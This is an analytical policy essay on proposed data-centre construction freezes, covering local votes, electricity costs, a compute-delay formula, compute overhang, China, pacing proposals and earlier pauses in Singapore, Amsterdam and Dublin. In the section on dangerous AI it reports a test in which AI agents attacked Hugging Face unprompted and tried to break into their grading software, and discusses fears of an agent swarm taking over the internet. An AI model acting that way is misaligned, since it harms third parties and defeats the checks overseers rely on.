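A survey of 1,000 adults in August produced a lower figure, 65%, with majorities among Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%). The researchers who ran it describe the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). All four polls asked about data centres close to home. Someone who doesn't want one nearby may accept one in another state, so although the polls are good evidence for letting towns refuse data centres, they are poor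 evidence of support for a national freeze.

The exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under 1,000 people where Applied Digital is building a $3 billion data centre. The measure there would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved any large project. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The measure would not have affected the existing site, but a councilman told The Straits Times that the company might have responded by trying to detach its land from the city, putting the tax revenue at risk.

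Clarksville, Arkansas, followed on 1 December, when about 65% of some 1,006 voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre (WKNO, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). The developer must repay the bonds and gets a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes due that month, on a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine (8 December), and a ban on sites of 25 MW or more in Mandan, North Dakota (15 December).

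In both Harwood and Clarksville, construction had begun before anyone voted. Supporters of data centres can reasonably reply that these voters knew an actual project and its benefits, whereas people elsewhere were often voting on what they feared. But once construction has begun, a vote is mostly about the terms on which a town will live with the data centre. Many Clarksville residents learned of the project only when work started, although the city had held several public meetings. In Harwood, construction started 21 days after the announcement.

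### Why builders do not pay the full cost

Data centres buy their own electricity and often pay for their own connection to the grid, but under present rules they mostly don't pay for their effect on everyone else's price. In March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centres. Bowring says they cannot keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, because PJM buys capacity for data centres and households in the same auction at the same price, so demand from data centres can still raise household bills.

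Local tax deals can reduce the builders' contribution further, but a discounted payment may still be large for a small county. On 1 December, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri, approved a partial tax break for a two-building site that the AI infrastructure company Crusoe plans. A Crusoe executive told them that the agreement would bring in almost $100 million over 25 years. The county's cost-benefit analysis projects much more, with up to $227 million for fire services alone and nearly $500 million for schools. KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports that the head of the local electric cooperative also expects rates for its roughly 13,000 members to rise less with the data centre than without it. The premise that builders do not pay is accurate for PJM's capacity market but doubtful as a general rule.

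### What a town can undo

No town is likely to demolish a data centre that cost billions of dollars. National Law Review notes that state law often gives an approved project vested rights, so later restrictions do not apply to it. Debra Hobbs, a former state representative who helped force the Clarksville vote, told the Arkansas Advocate that she did not think anyone could do more to stop the project there.

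The building is permanent for practical purposes, but some of its effects are not. Regulators can change electricity rates every few years, and governments can tighten limits on noise, water and emissions at sites that already operate. Spending on power lines and power plants is harder to reverse, because customers pay for them over decades even if the data centre closes. So the argument from permanence is strongest for location and grid spending, and it supports settling both before construction starts. It gives much less reason to delay a project over rules that could apply just as well afterwards.

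A moratorium also benefits companies that already have data centres, a side effect its supporters seldom mention. When new sites become harder to build, existing ones face less competition and can charge higher rents, as National Law Review tells its industry readers.

### Towns, states or Congress

Suppose that construction should wait for rules in at least some places. It's a further question whether Congress should impose the wait.

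The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that towns face a collective action problem. A data centre in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's region. If the town refuses, the developer can go to a neighbour with weaker rules, as happened when a project that met resistance in Memphis moved across the state line into Mississippi. The people who objected are then still exposed to the project's air pollution but no longer have any say over it.

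Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, has described facing the same pressure when he accepted a data centre. In an interview relayed by Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, he said he signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital and moved fast because he expected the neighbouring city of Fargo to take the project otherwise. Harwood would then have had the data centre next door and none of the tax revenue. Given that belief, accepting the project made sense even for a mayor who would have preferred no data centre at all. If every mayor reasons this way, developers can build almost anywhere and on generous terms.

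Opponents reply that a national freeze would remove the local choice its supporters say they want to protect. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* points out that places such as Prince George's County in Maryland have already stopped issuing permits, and that a federal halt would take the decision from towns that want a data centre. The libertarian magazine also cites Loudoun County in Virginia, where data-centre taxes helped to lower the car tax. Cato, which counts 116 municipal moratoriums by the end of June, similarly argues that AI policy is largely a federal matter but land use is a local one, and that federal control over where data centres are built could spread to other kinds of building.

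This objection is strong where the costs stay local. Callaway County's commissioners voted unanimously for their project, and it is hard to see what someone in Vermont gains by stopping it. The objection is much weaker in PJM, where one town's approval can help raise prices in 13 states without any of the other towns getting a vote. Reason also makes local refusal sound easier than it is. A town can refuse a project only if it hears about it in time, and a developer may sue, as happened in Hill County, Texas.

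The spillovers do not require a national halt, though. PJM and its federal regulator can change who pays for capacity across the whole region. Congress could also set minimum standards for every town, so that developers could not avoid them by moving to the next one. AI Now asks for something close to this, since it wants federal rules to leave states and towns free to go further. It also wants its moratorium to be "time-bound", yet it cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which has no end date, as a strong example. One of the bill's conditions would give communities the power to approve or reject data centres, but towns would get that choice back only after Congress had also met the conditions on jobs, AI products and the climate.

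### Whether cost-sharing tariffs would be enough

A utility's tariff is its published list of rates and terms for selling power. A cost-sharing tariff puts data centres in their own customer class and charges them for the lines, substations and plants that the utility builds to serve them. It can also require minimum payments for years, so that other customers don't have to cover the cost if a project shrinks or closes. Representative Landsman's rate bill would make such charges compulsory for large sites, unlike the bill that the House has passed.

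In the Texas model, Zhou and colleagues attribute 32% of the increase in household costs to transmission charges and 68% to higher wholesale prices. Even a tariff that made data centres pay for every new power line would therefore take at most about half a cent off the 1.64-cent increase. The other 1.1 cents arises because data centres bid for the same electricity as everyone else, which dividing up grid costs differently would not change. Badly designed charges could raise the increase to 1.87 cents if they let data centres escape their share of transmission costs altogether.

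Adding supply reduces the increase more. When the researchers allowed new gas plants near the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. Bowring's proposal for PJM also relies on new supply. Data centres would contract for their own generation, and PJM would hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that could not. Households would then stop paying for capacity that only data centres need. After the July auction, PJM was preparing a narrower measure, a one-time purchase to cover a shortfall of about 6.8 GW.

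Tariffs combined with a requirement that developers add new generating capacity could probably resolve most of the complaints about electricity bills without stopping any project whose owner was willing to pay. They would also slow construction, because turbines are scarce. For many developers, the quickest way to comply is to burn gas on site, which keeps the expense off the region's electricity bills but exposes people living nearby to air pollution. The tariffs would therefore need to be paired with air-quality limits.

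Bills are also a smaller part of the opposition than the political debate suggests. Asked in the August survey to explain their opposition in their own words, 10% of respondents mentioned utility costs. Environmental harm came first at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15% and distrust of AI or its makers at 13%. Limits on water use, noise and emissions, along with public hearings and an end to secret agreements, would address many of these complaints, and a state can write such rules within months. If developers can break ground in 21 days, a pause while the rules are written makes sense, and New York's order has roughly that form. The federal bill would keep construction stopped long after such rules were in place, and the case for that has to rest on the dangers of AI itself.

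## The argument from dangerous AI, and how much delay a building freeze buys

The sponsors of the federal bill want it to slow AI down, not just to protect electricity customers. When the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced it in March, the press release called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The argument has five steps:

1. AI much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe.
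2. How capable AI becomes depends on compute.
3. Compute on the necessary scale needs large, visible buildings.
4. Stopping those buildings therefore delays dangerous AI.
5. People will use the extra time to make AI safer.

However, compute is only one of the things that make AI more capable, and the bill does little to ensure that anyone uses the delay well.

### The danger, and what the time is for

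Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its output scores well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they cannot debug it as they would ordinary software. A model can also score well for reasons its developers did not intend. The more it can do on its own, the more damage it can cause if its aims differ from theirs.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. The U.S. Senate bill quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks that careful developers can make the risks very small. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei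 (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His fear isn't a measurement, but the argument for delay doesn't need a precise probability. Even a few per cent chance of catastrophe would justify a large sacrifice, provided that the freeze reduced that chance.

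Whether a delay would help depends partly on how people used the time. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Governments could also take precautions outside AI research, such as improving security around biological laboratories, which Noahpinion mentions in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

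The federal bill gives Congress a reason to write rules, but it neither funds safety research nor requires companies to do any. A company could spend the whole freeze making its models more capable.

### Working out the delay

Researchers often combine progress in hardware and software into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

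Now suppose that a freeze holds physical compute constant for a year while methods keep improving. Effective compute then grows only threefold, which would normally take just under five months. Companies end the year about seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. In general, if physical compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, a freeze of T months delays progress by about

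T × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction is simply the share of progress that comes from adding hardware.

Nobody knows either input precisely. Epoch AI has estimated that each year the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold and algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. A g of 5 is probably too high for a construction freeze, because training runs also grew when companies ran them for longer or gave them a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI also found that capacity at the largest single site doubles every seven months, which implies a g of about 3.3. The four largest builders spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Assuming each dollar also buys about 35% more compute, g is about 2.5.

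*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written by Leahy and Alfour for the campaign group ControlAI, provides a rough check on the rate of algorithmic progress. It cites the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimates that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, originally cost perhaps $43,000 to develop and that training its equivalent today costs about $73. That is a 2.5-fold improvement each year for seven years, but the figure includes falling hardware prices and concerns one small, old model.

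Software progress may now be faster because AI does more of the research. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's rate of capability progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because the company was using its own AI. Anthropic kept much of the evidence unpublished for commercial reasons. The finding makes an a of 6 seem plausible, since that corresponds to software progress about 1.6 times as fast as an a of 3.

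| Assumptions | g | a | Delay from a 12-month freeze | Freeze needed for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in training compute | 5 | 3 | 7.1 months | 20 months |
| Growth of the largest single site | 3.3 | 3 | 6.2 months | 23 months |
| Slower hardware, faster software | 2.5 | 6 | 4.1 months | 35 months |

A one-year halt therefore gives about four to seven months of delay. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, a freeze would have to last between 20 months and about six years. The federal bill has no end date, so its freeze could in principle last that long. New York's pause would be too short even if every state copied it.

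### What the formula leaves out

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so improving algorithms also requires chips. If a freeze left too few chips for experiments and algorithmic efficiency only doubled over the year instead of tripling, the delay in the table's first row would rise from seven months to nine. Researchers disagree about how much experiments depend on additional compute. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that AI able to do researchers' work could speed up software progress considerably even without a large increase in compute for experiments. It cites improvements made after the main training run, such as better ways of prompting a model or letting it use tools.

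Companies could also shift chips from serving users to training. Where the table assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold, a company that doubled the share of its compute used for training would gain about three months of progress. This would cut the seven-month delay to four and the four-month delay to one. The company could do this only once, and it would lose paying customers. Growing demand might instead lead companies to shift chips from training to serving users, since a shortage would raise the price they can charge for answers. It's hard to tell which effect would be larger, but a company that thought it was close to a breakthrough would have a strong reason to favour training.

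The formula also assumes that construction stops completely. If companies built enough elsewhere for their compute to double during the year instead of growing fivefold, a one-year freeze would delay them by only about four months. If a law exempted projects already under way, as a permit pause does, growth in compute would hardly slow at first.

Finally, effective compute measures progress rather than danger. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, if the growing use of AI to develop AI goes far enough and has enough compute, it could lead to a system that designs its own successor. Anthropic does not consider this inevitable, and nobody knows how much compute it would take. If it takes far more than companies have now, a long freeze might keep them below that amount for years. If existing data centres already suffice, a freeze could only slow the research needed to build such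 a system.

### Compute overhang

Companies could stockpile chips during a freeze and make up some of the delay when it ends. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute when the freeze begins and would normally have added 150 over the next year, as in the table's last row. Chip factories halve production, so the companies store 75 units instead. Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold. On the last day of the freeze, effective compute is 600, compared with 1,500 without a freeze. If companies could switch on all the stored chips the next morning, effective compute would jump by 75% to 1,050, and the delay would shrink from four months to about a month and a half. If they had stored all 150 units, no delay would remain.

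The main worry is the jump itself, because researchers and regulators learn from each generation of models before the next one arrives. After a sudden release of chips, models could gain in weeks abilities that would otherwise have taken months, and people would have less chance to notice that something was going wrong.

The example exaggerates how easily companies could do this. Stored chips need buildings with power and liquid cooling, and the federal bill would stop those too. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so few companies would want to stockpile them without knowing when they could use them. Companies could still prepare by building power plants away from the sites, which the bill does not seem to forbid, and better methods would accumulate in any case.

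A pause on training that allowed construction to continue would create a larger overhang than a building freeze would, because the new chips would already be in working data centres. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls compute that an international agreement keeps out of AI research "dry tinder", because its release could cause extremely fast progress if the agreement collapsed. The forecasting group has proposed that countries be able to destroy one another's compute if that happened. Overhang is therefore a weaker objection to a building freeze than to the training pause that activists wanted in 2023. Congress could reduce the remaining problem by letting capacity return in stages, but the Sanders bill has no such provision.

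### Would companies find another way?

Some people who fear superintelligence oppose the bill. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but in April 2026 it came out against a construction freeze. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies want buildings only as a means to superintelligence, and that companies unable to build will put the money and talent into better algorithms and run increasingly powerful models in existing data centres.

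The delay formula already allows for ordinary progress in algorithms, so this objection works only if a freeze would make software progress much faster. To cancel the effect of a freeze entirely, algorithms would have to improve fifteenfold in a year, which is about 2.5 times as fast as in the table's first row and 1.5 times as fast as in its last. Companies would have to achieve this without additional chips for experiments. Money diverted from construction would help, but the supply of good researchers is limited. Companies would be unlikely to make up the whole delay on the first row's figures, but it is a real possibility on the last row's, where AI does more of the research.

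ControlAI also thinks that a law against a precursor of superintelligence will fail because it doesn't prohibit superintelligence itself. Sanders partly answers this with his other bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. Supporters can reasonably say that the moratorium would slow the supply of compute while the other bill would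 address its most dangerous use. But Congress could pass one without the other, and the moratorium alone would allow a company to build superintelligence in the data centres it already has.

ControlAI's next objection is that American companies would build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The bill's export clause is a serious answer because it would block chips for AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. The clause could apply even to chips that never enter the United States, including those made in Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are produced. The bill borrows definitions from existing export law that cover shipments between foreign countries, and American export rules already apply to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The clause would therefore probably stop most new sites abroad that relied on American chip designs, if the government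 could enforce it.

The clause would not stop an American company from renting foreign data centres that already have their chips. Smugglers would have more to gain, and foreign chip designers would have a large market to themselves. The clause would therefore make moving abroad much harder for perhaps a few years. It would also seriously harm American chip companies and allies that have done nothing to provoke a ban.

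### Unilateral disarmament

A harder problem is that China could keep building with its own chips. Leahy and Alfour call the freeze "unilateral disarmament". Compute has many uses besides superintelligence, including warfare, cyber defence, biology and mathematics, so a country that stops adding to it gives up some military and economic strength. They see no reason to think China would join the freeze out of goodwill.

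Some of the bill's supporters would reply that the United States is far enough ahead of China to accept some delay. AI Futures Project estimates the lead at about 4 to 8 months. But Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American methods and by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted altogether.

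A construction freeze would slow American AI companies without halting them. By the delay formula, they would still advance at between about 40% and two thirds of their normal pace. If China needs a year to close a gap of four to eight months without new American models to copy, it advances alone at between a third and two thirds of the normal American pace, so the American lead might shrink only slowly. If China kept up with the normal American pace, a one-year freeze would shrink the lead by four to seven months, which could be all of it. The outcome depends heavily on how much China's progress relies on American companies, which outsiders can only estimate.

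The American lead is also less secure than it looks. AI Futures Project notes that American companies cannot reliably protect their models from theft by foreign governments. If the United States rushes to build a very powerful system, China might therefore have the same system soon afterwards. Going slower while improving security could leave the United States further ahead. This is a good argument for going slower in general, but it supports a construction freeze only if companies use the time to improve their security, which the bill does not require.

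AI Futures Project answers the China objection by saying that the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. That would work if the government had limited how companies use their chips, because they could return chips to training almost at once. It would work badly after a freeze on buildings, because developers would have to bring back construction crews and order equipment that is already scarce, and the first new capacity might take a year or more to arrive. A building freeze is therefore riskier than a limit on training if the lead turns out to be smaller than expected.

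ControlAI would instead have countries sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough of them have joined, so no country would have to stop first. Inspectors would verify compliance, and countries that broke the rules could face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. The weakness is that companies keep adding chips until enough countries join. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to inspections.

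The bill's export clause is a partial version of ControlAI's approach. It offers American chips to countries that adopt comparable laws, but it doesn't make the American halt conditional on anything that China does. The clause could put pressure on allies that depend on American chips, but much less on China, which is trying to replace them. The disarmament objection therefore holds for a long freeze by the United States alone, but is much weaker for a six-month freeze, which would delay progress by two to four months.

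### The political company a freeze keeps

Other safety advocates opposed Sanders's plan for political reasons soon after he set it out in March. They thought public hostility to data centres came largely from weak complaints about water and electricity, and that a moratorium would tie the fear of superintelligence to those complaints and to left-wing politics. Opponents could then dismiss later attempts to control compute directly as environmentalism in disguise. The advocates also doubted that a freeze would survive industry lobbying long enough to matter. They thought the best outcome would be for the bill to get Washington talking about a pause and then fail.

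They are right about where the opposition comes from. In the August survey of attitudes to data centres, respondents mentioned environmental harm about twice as often as distrust of AI or its makers. They are less fair in calling the complaints weak, at least those about electricity prices in the PJM region. The opposition isn't confined to the left either, since it includes Republican respondents in the survey and Senator Hawley, who has called for a moratorium.

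There is also little sign so far of a backlash against AI safety. Within six months of the bill's introduction, a large group of AI company employees had asked for the means to slow AI if necessary, and several chief executives had backed slower development. The July attack on Hugging Face probably did more to prompt this than Sanders did. It is hard to blame the moratorium for Trump's refusal to slow down, because he had rejected mandatory rules for AI anyway.

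The coalition's members also want different things, which is a more lasting difficulty. Within a year or two, tariffs and new power plants could satisfy people who object to their electricity bills. If they then lost interest, supporters who fear superintelligence would have to defend the freeze without them, possibly before Congress had passed any rules on AI products.

### Slowing development without stopping construction

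On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that instead asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Each company fears that rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

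The signatories wanted an international effort to develop technical and legal means of controlling the pace of AI development, particularly where AI automates AI research. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. In September, sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging the companies themselves to coordinate on a slower pace until safety work had caught up.

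Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gave more detail. In it, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great and he believes companies can build it safely.

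Amodei now wants a federal law that would apply only to the leading companies. They would have to assess the risks when they began training a new model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. Regulators could block training, use or release if the danger was unacceptable. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. According to Diario TI, he prefers thresholds based on what a model can do to caps on compute, although he has not proposed any values. In the meantime, Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research that improves capabilities.

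None of the rules on Amodei's list would stop data-centre construction. Anthropic could comply with all of them while continuing to add chips, and the chips could serve customers or safety researchers during the waiting periods. The rules address the danger that worries him much more directly than a construction freeze would, but they depend on regulators who can measure that danger. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project argue that nobody yet can, and that official approval might therefore make dangerous development look safe. Their argument appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, along with criticism from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the waiting periods are too short to prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

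The same article quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and left the government with little power to block dangerous models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports many of the proposals but thinks Amodei exaggerates the threat from China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. Amodei couldn't then cite fear of China as a reason to refuse, so his answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause rests on his confidence that AI can be made safe.

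The AI Futures Project would regulate what companies do with their chips. Its simplest proposal would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which amounts to a pause in training. A milder version would reserve about 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as if companies spent another 5% of their compute on capabilities directly.

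That plan could cause a delay much sooner than a building freeze. Suppose companies now use half of their compute to develop more capable models. (The true share varies, and companies rarely publish it.) Cutting that share to an effective 10% would reduce the compute for that work by a factor of five. In the first row of the table, a fivefold reduction causes a delay of about seven months, the same as a year without construction. The reduction would happen as soon as the rule took effect, and researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, which would probably lengthen the delay. Customers would keep their service, and companies would keep most of the income from it.

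Enforcement would be harder, however, than for a construction freeze, where an inspector needs only to see whether anyone is building. Auditors would need access to each company's systems to check that chips assigned to customers were serving them, and that nobody was training new models on the answers. The group thinks the government could begin with little preparation, but would do better to test the rules first. Easier enforcement is the strongest practical reason to prefer a freeze, and it would matter most if companies could not be trusted to report how they used their chips.

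## What earlier pauses on data-centre building did

Supporters of a moratorium expect it to give governments time to write better rules, and opponents expect developers to build somewhere else. Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin all stopped approving new data centres for a year or more between 2019 and 2025, so there is some evidence on both predictions. All three let companies continue projects already under way, which in Dublin allowed data centres' electricity use to almost double during the freeze.

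### Singapore and the boom in Johor

Singapore has little land to spare. In 2019 its government told the industry that it was pausing the growth of data centres while it reviewed their use of land, water and energy, according to *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022) by IMDA, the country's digital-industry regulator. The authorities confirmed the pause publicly only at the end of 2020 and lifted it in January 2022, according to *After the moratorium how Singapore plans to stay in data center race* in the trade publication DCD. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports that companies still completed some existing projects and expansions during the pause.

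After its pause, Singapore made companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity instead of approving projects as they arrived. In July 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to four operators, chosen from more than 20 proposals, according to the state economic development board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). The winners promised efficient equipment, better international connections and wider investment in Singapore. A second round opened in December 2025 with stricter terms. At least half of a site's power had to come from approved green sources, and cooling and other overheads could add no more than 25% to the electricity used by the computers, down from 30%, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. The government awarded 200 MW in August 2026.

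Singapore's first new capacity came four years after its pause began. The country has allocated only about 280 MW in seven years, a quarter of the 1,118 MW now running there.

Much of the growth happened in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had 10 MW of data centres in 2021, according to figures from the property consultancy JLL in W.Media's *Johor & Kuala Lumpur to emerge as Southeast Asia's biggest data center*. It now has 1,110 MW, almost as much as Singapore, according to figures from the consultancy Knight Frank in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as the $35 billion beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium.

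Singapore's pause is the best-known example of displacement, but the timing makes its link to Johor's growth less clear. Johor had only 10 MW two years into the pause, and nearly all of its growth came later. Some delay is to be expected because building takes time, but Singapore's tight rationing after 2022 and the worldwide demand for AI probably contributed at least as much as the original pause. Johor also had cheap land and electricity and a welcoming government. Its planned capacity of 7,000 MW is more than six times what Singapore has, so Singapore could never have accommodated most of it.

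Johor has since become less welcoming. In February 2026 residents protested against a 300 MW complex, complaining about dust and low water pressure, though its owner denied causing the water problem. The state has stopped approving the most water-intensive designs, which can use up to 50 million litres a day. According to CNA's *Malaysia's curb on non-AI data centres seen as 'strategic throttle'*, the federal government has also been turning away data centres unrelated to AI for about two years. A property analyst quoted by Khaleej Times thinks some investment may now move to countries such as Thailand. Singapore's restrictions therefore shifted some of the burden of data centres to people who had no say in the restrictions, and Malaysia went on to impose its own.

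### Amsterdam and the Dutch limit on very large sites

On 11 July 2019 the councils of Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer each adopted a *voorbereidingsbesluit*, a planning measure that freezes development while a council prepares new zoning rules. Haarlemmermeer's official notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), states that officials had to put building permit applications on hold and that nobody could appeal. The measure lasted one year. The Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body, said in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019) that the measure did not affect projects already under way.

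The councils mainly wanted to save space, but electricity was also short. Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) found that most of the region had very little power available for more data centres.

The pause ended on schedule. In 2020 the two councils each designated four areas where data centres could grow, and limited their total power demand until 2030. Amsterdam's limit was 670 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit of grid-connection capacity close to megawatts). For Haarlemmermeer, the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* gives 750 MVA, while the law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* gives 550. This sequence of a short halt, a plan and then more construction is close to what supporters of a moratorium promise. The association welcomed the clarity, but its managing director, Stijn Grove, later said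 that the halt had been unnecessary because policy had not really changed. Amsterdam already had strict rules on energy efficiency, but the new policy also set where data centres could go and how much power they could draw.

Amsterdam's market didn't recover quickly. DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* quotes the association's 2024 report, which says that international demand fell sharply and moved elsewhere in Europe. The article also cites the property firm CBRE, which found that Amsterdam added 62 MW in 2023, the least of Europe's five main markets. By the association's figures, the councils had planned for about 137 MVA a year. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, but Amsterdam was apparently growing at less than half the permitted rate, so the limits themselves can't have been the main obstacle, and overloaded grids are a more likely one. Edgar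 van Essen, who runs a local data-centre company, blames the city's reputation. He thinks American companies read that Amsterdam was closed and looked no further, although neighbouring municipalities were still open.

National restrictions followed in 2022. The government first ordered municipalities to postpone building applications for "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that big technology companies use (DLA Piper, 2022). It then barred new ones from most of the country, using thresholds of 70 MW and 10 hectares, with exceptions in the north. The ban exempts sites that already existed or had permission, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*. This allowed Google to break ground on a €600 million data centre in Groningen in April 2024. Meta's plan for a 200 MW site at Zeewolde failed because lawmakers refused to sell the part of the land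 that belonged to the state, not because of the ban.

Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer tightened their own rules again in December 2023. People in the industry who fear that a temporary pause will lead to permanent limits can fairly cite the Netherlands. But the pause may have contributed little to the later limits, since the shortage of grid capacity would probably have forced some anyway.

### Dublin's freeze on grid connections

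In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Ireland never formally declared a moratorium, which the CRU thought inappropriate, but the CRU's criteria were so demanding that they amounted to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Shortly before Christmas the national grid operator, EirGrid, began telling companies that it would not connect new data centres in the Dublin area until at least 2028.

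Projects that already had connection agreements could go ahead. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*, an early report by the national broadcaster, counted eight data centres under construction around Dublin, another 30 with planning permission and seven waiting for it. It suggested there might be little or no lull in activity.

Annual figures from the Central Statistics Office (CSO) largely support this. They cover the whole country, but 65 of Ireland's 70 data centres were in the Dublin area when the freeze began.

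| Year | Electricity used by data centres (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of national consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Data centres' consumption rose by 91% in four years. Growth slowed in both percentage and absolute terms, with data centres adding 1,261 GWh in 2022 and 690 GWh in 2025. The freeze probably contributed as companies finished projects started earlier, but the figures can't separate its effect from other causes.

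Companies could keep growing because they held agreements for far more power than they used. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) puts the contracted total at 2 GW. Consumption in 2025 works out at an average of about 0.9 GW. Sites never use their full allowance all the time, but this still leaves a lot of room to expand, and KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* expects existing agreements to provide much of the growth up to 2034.

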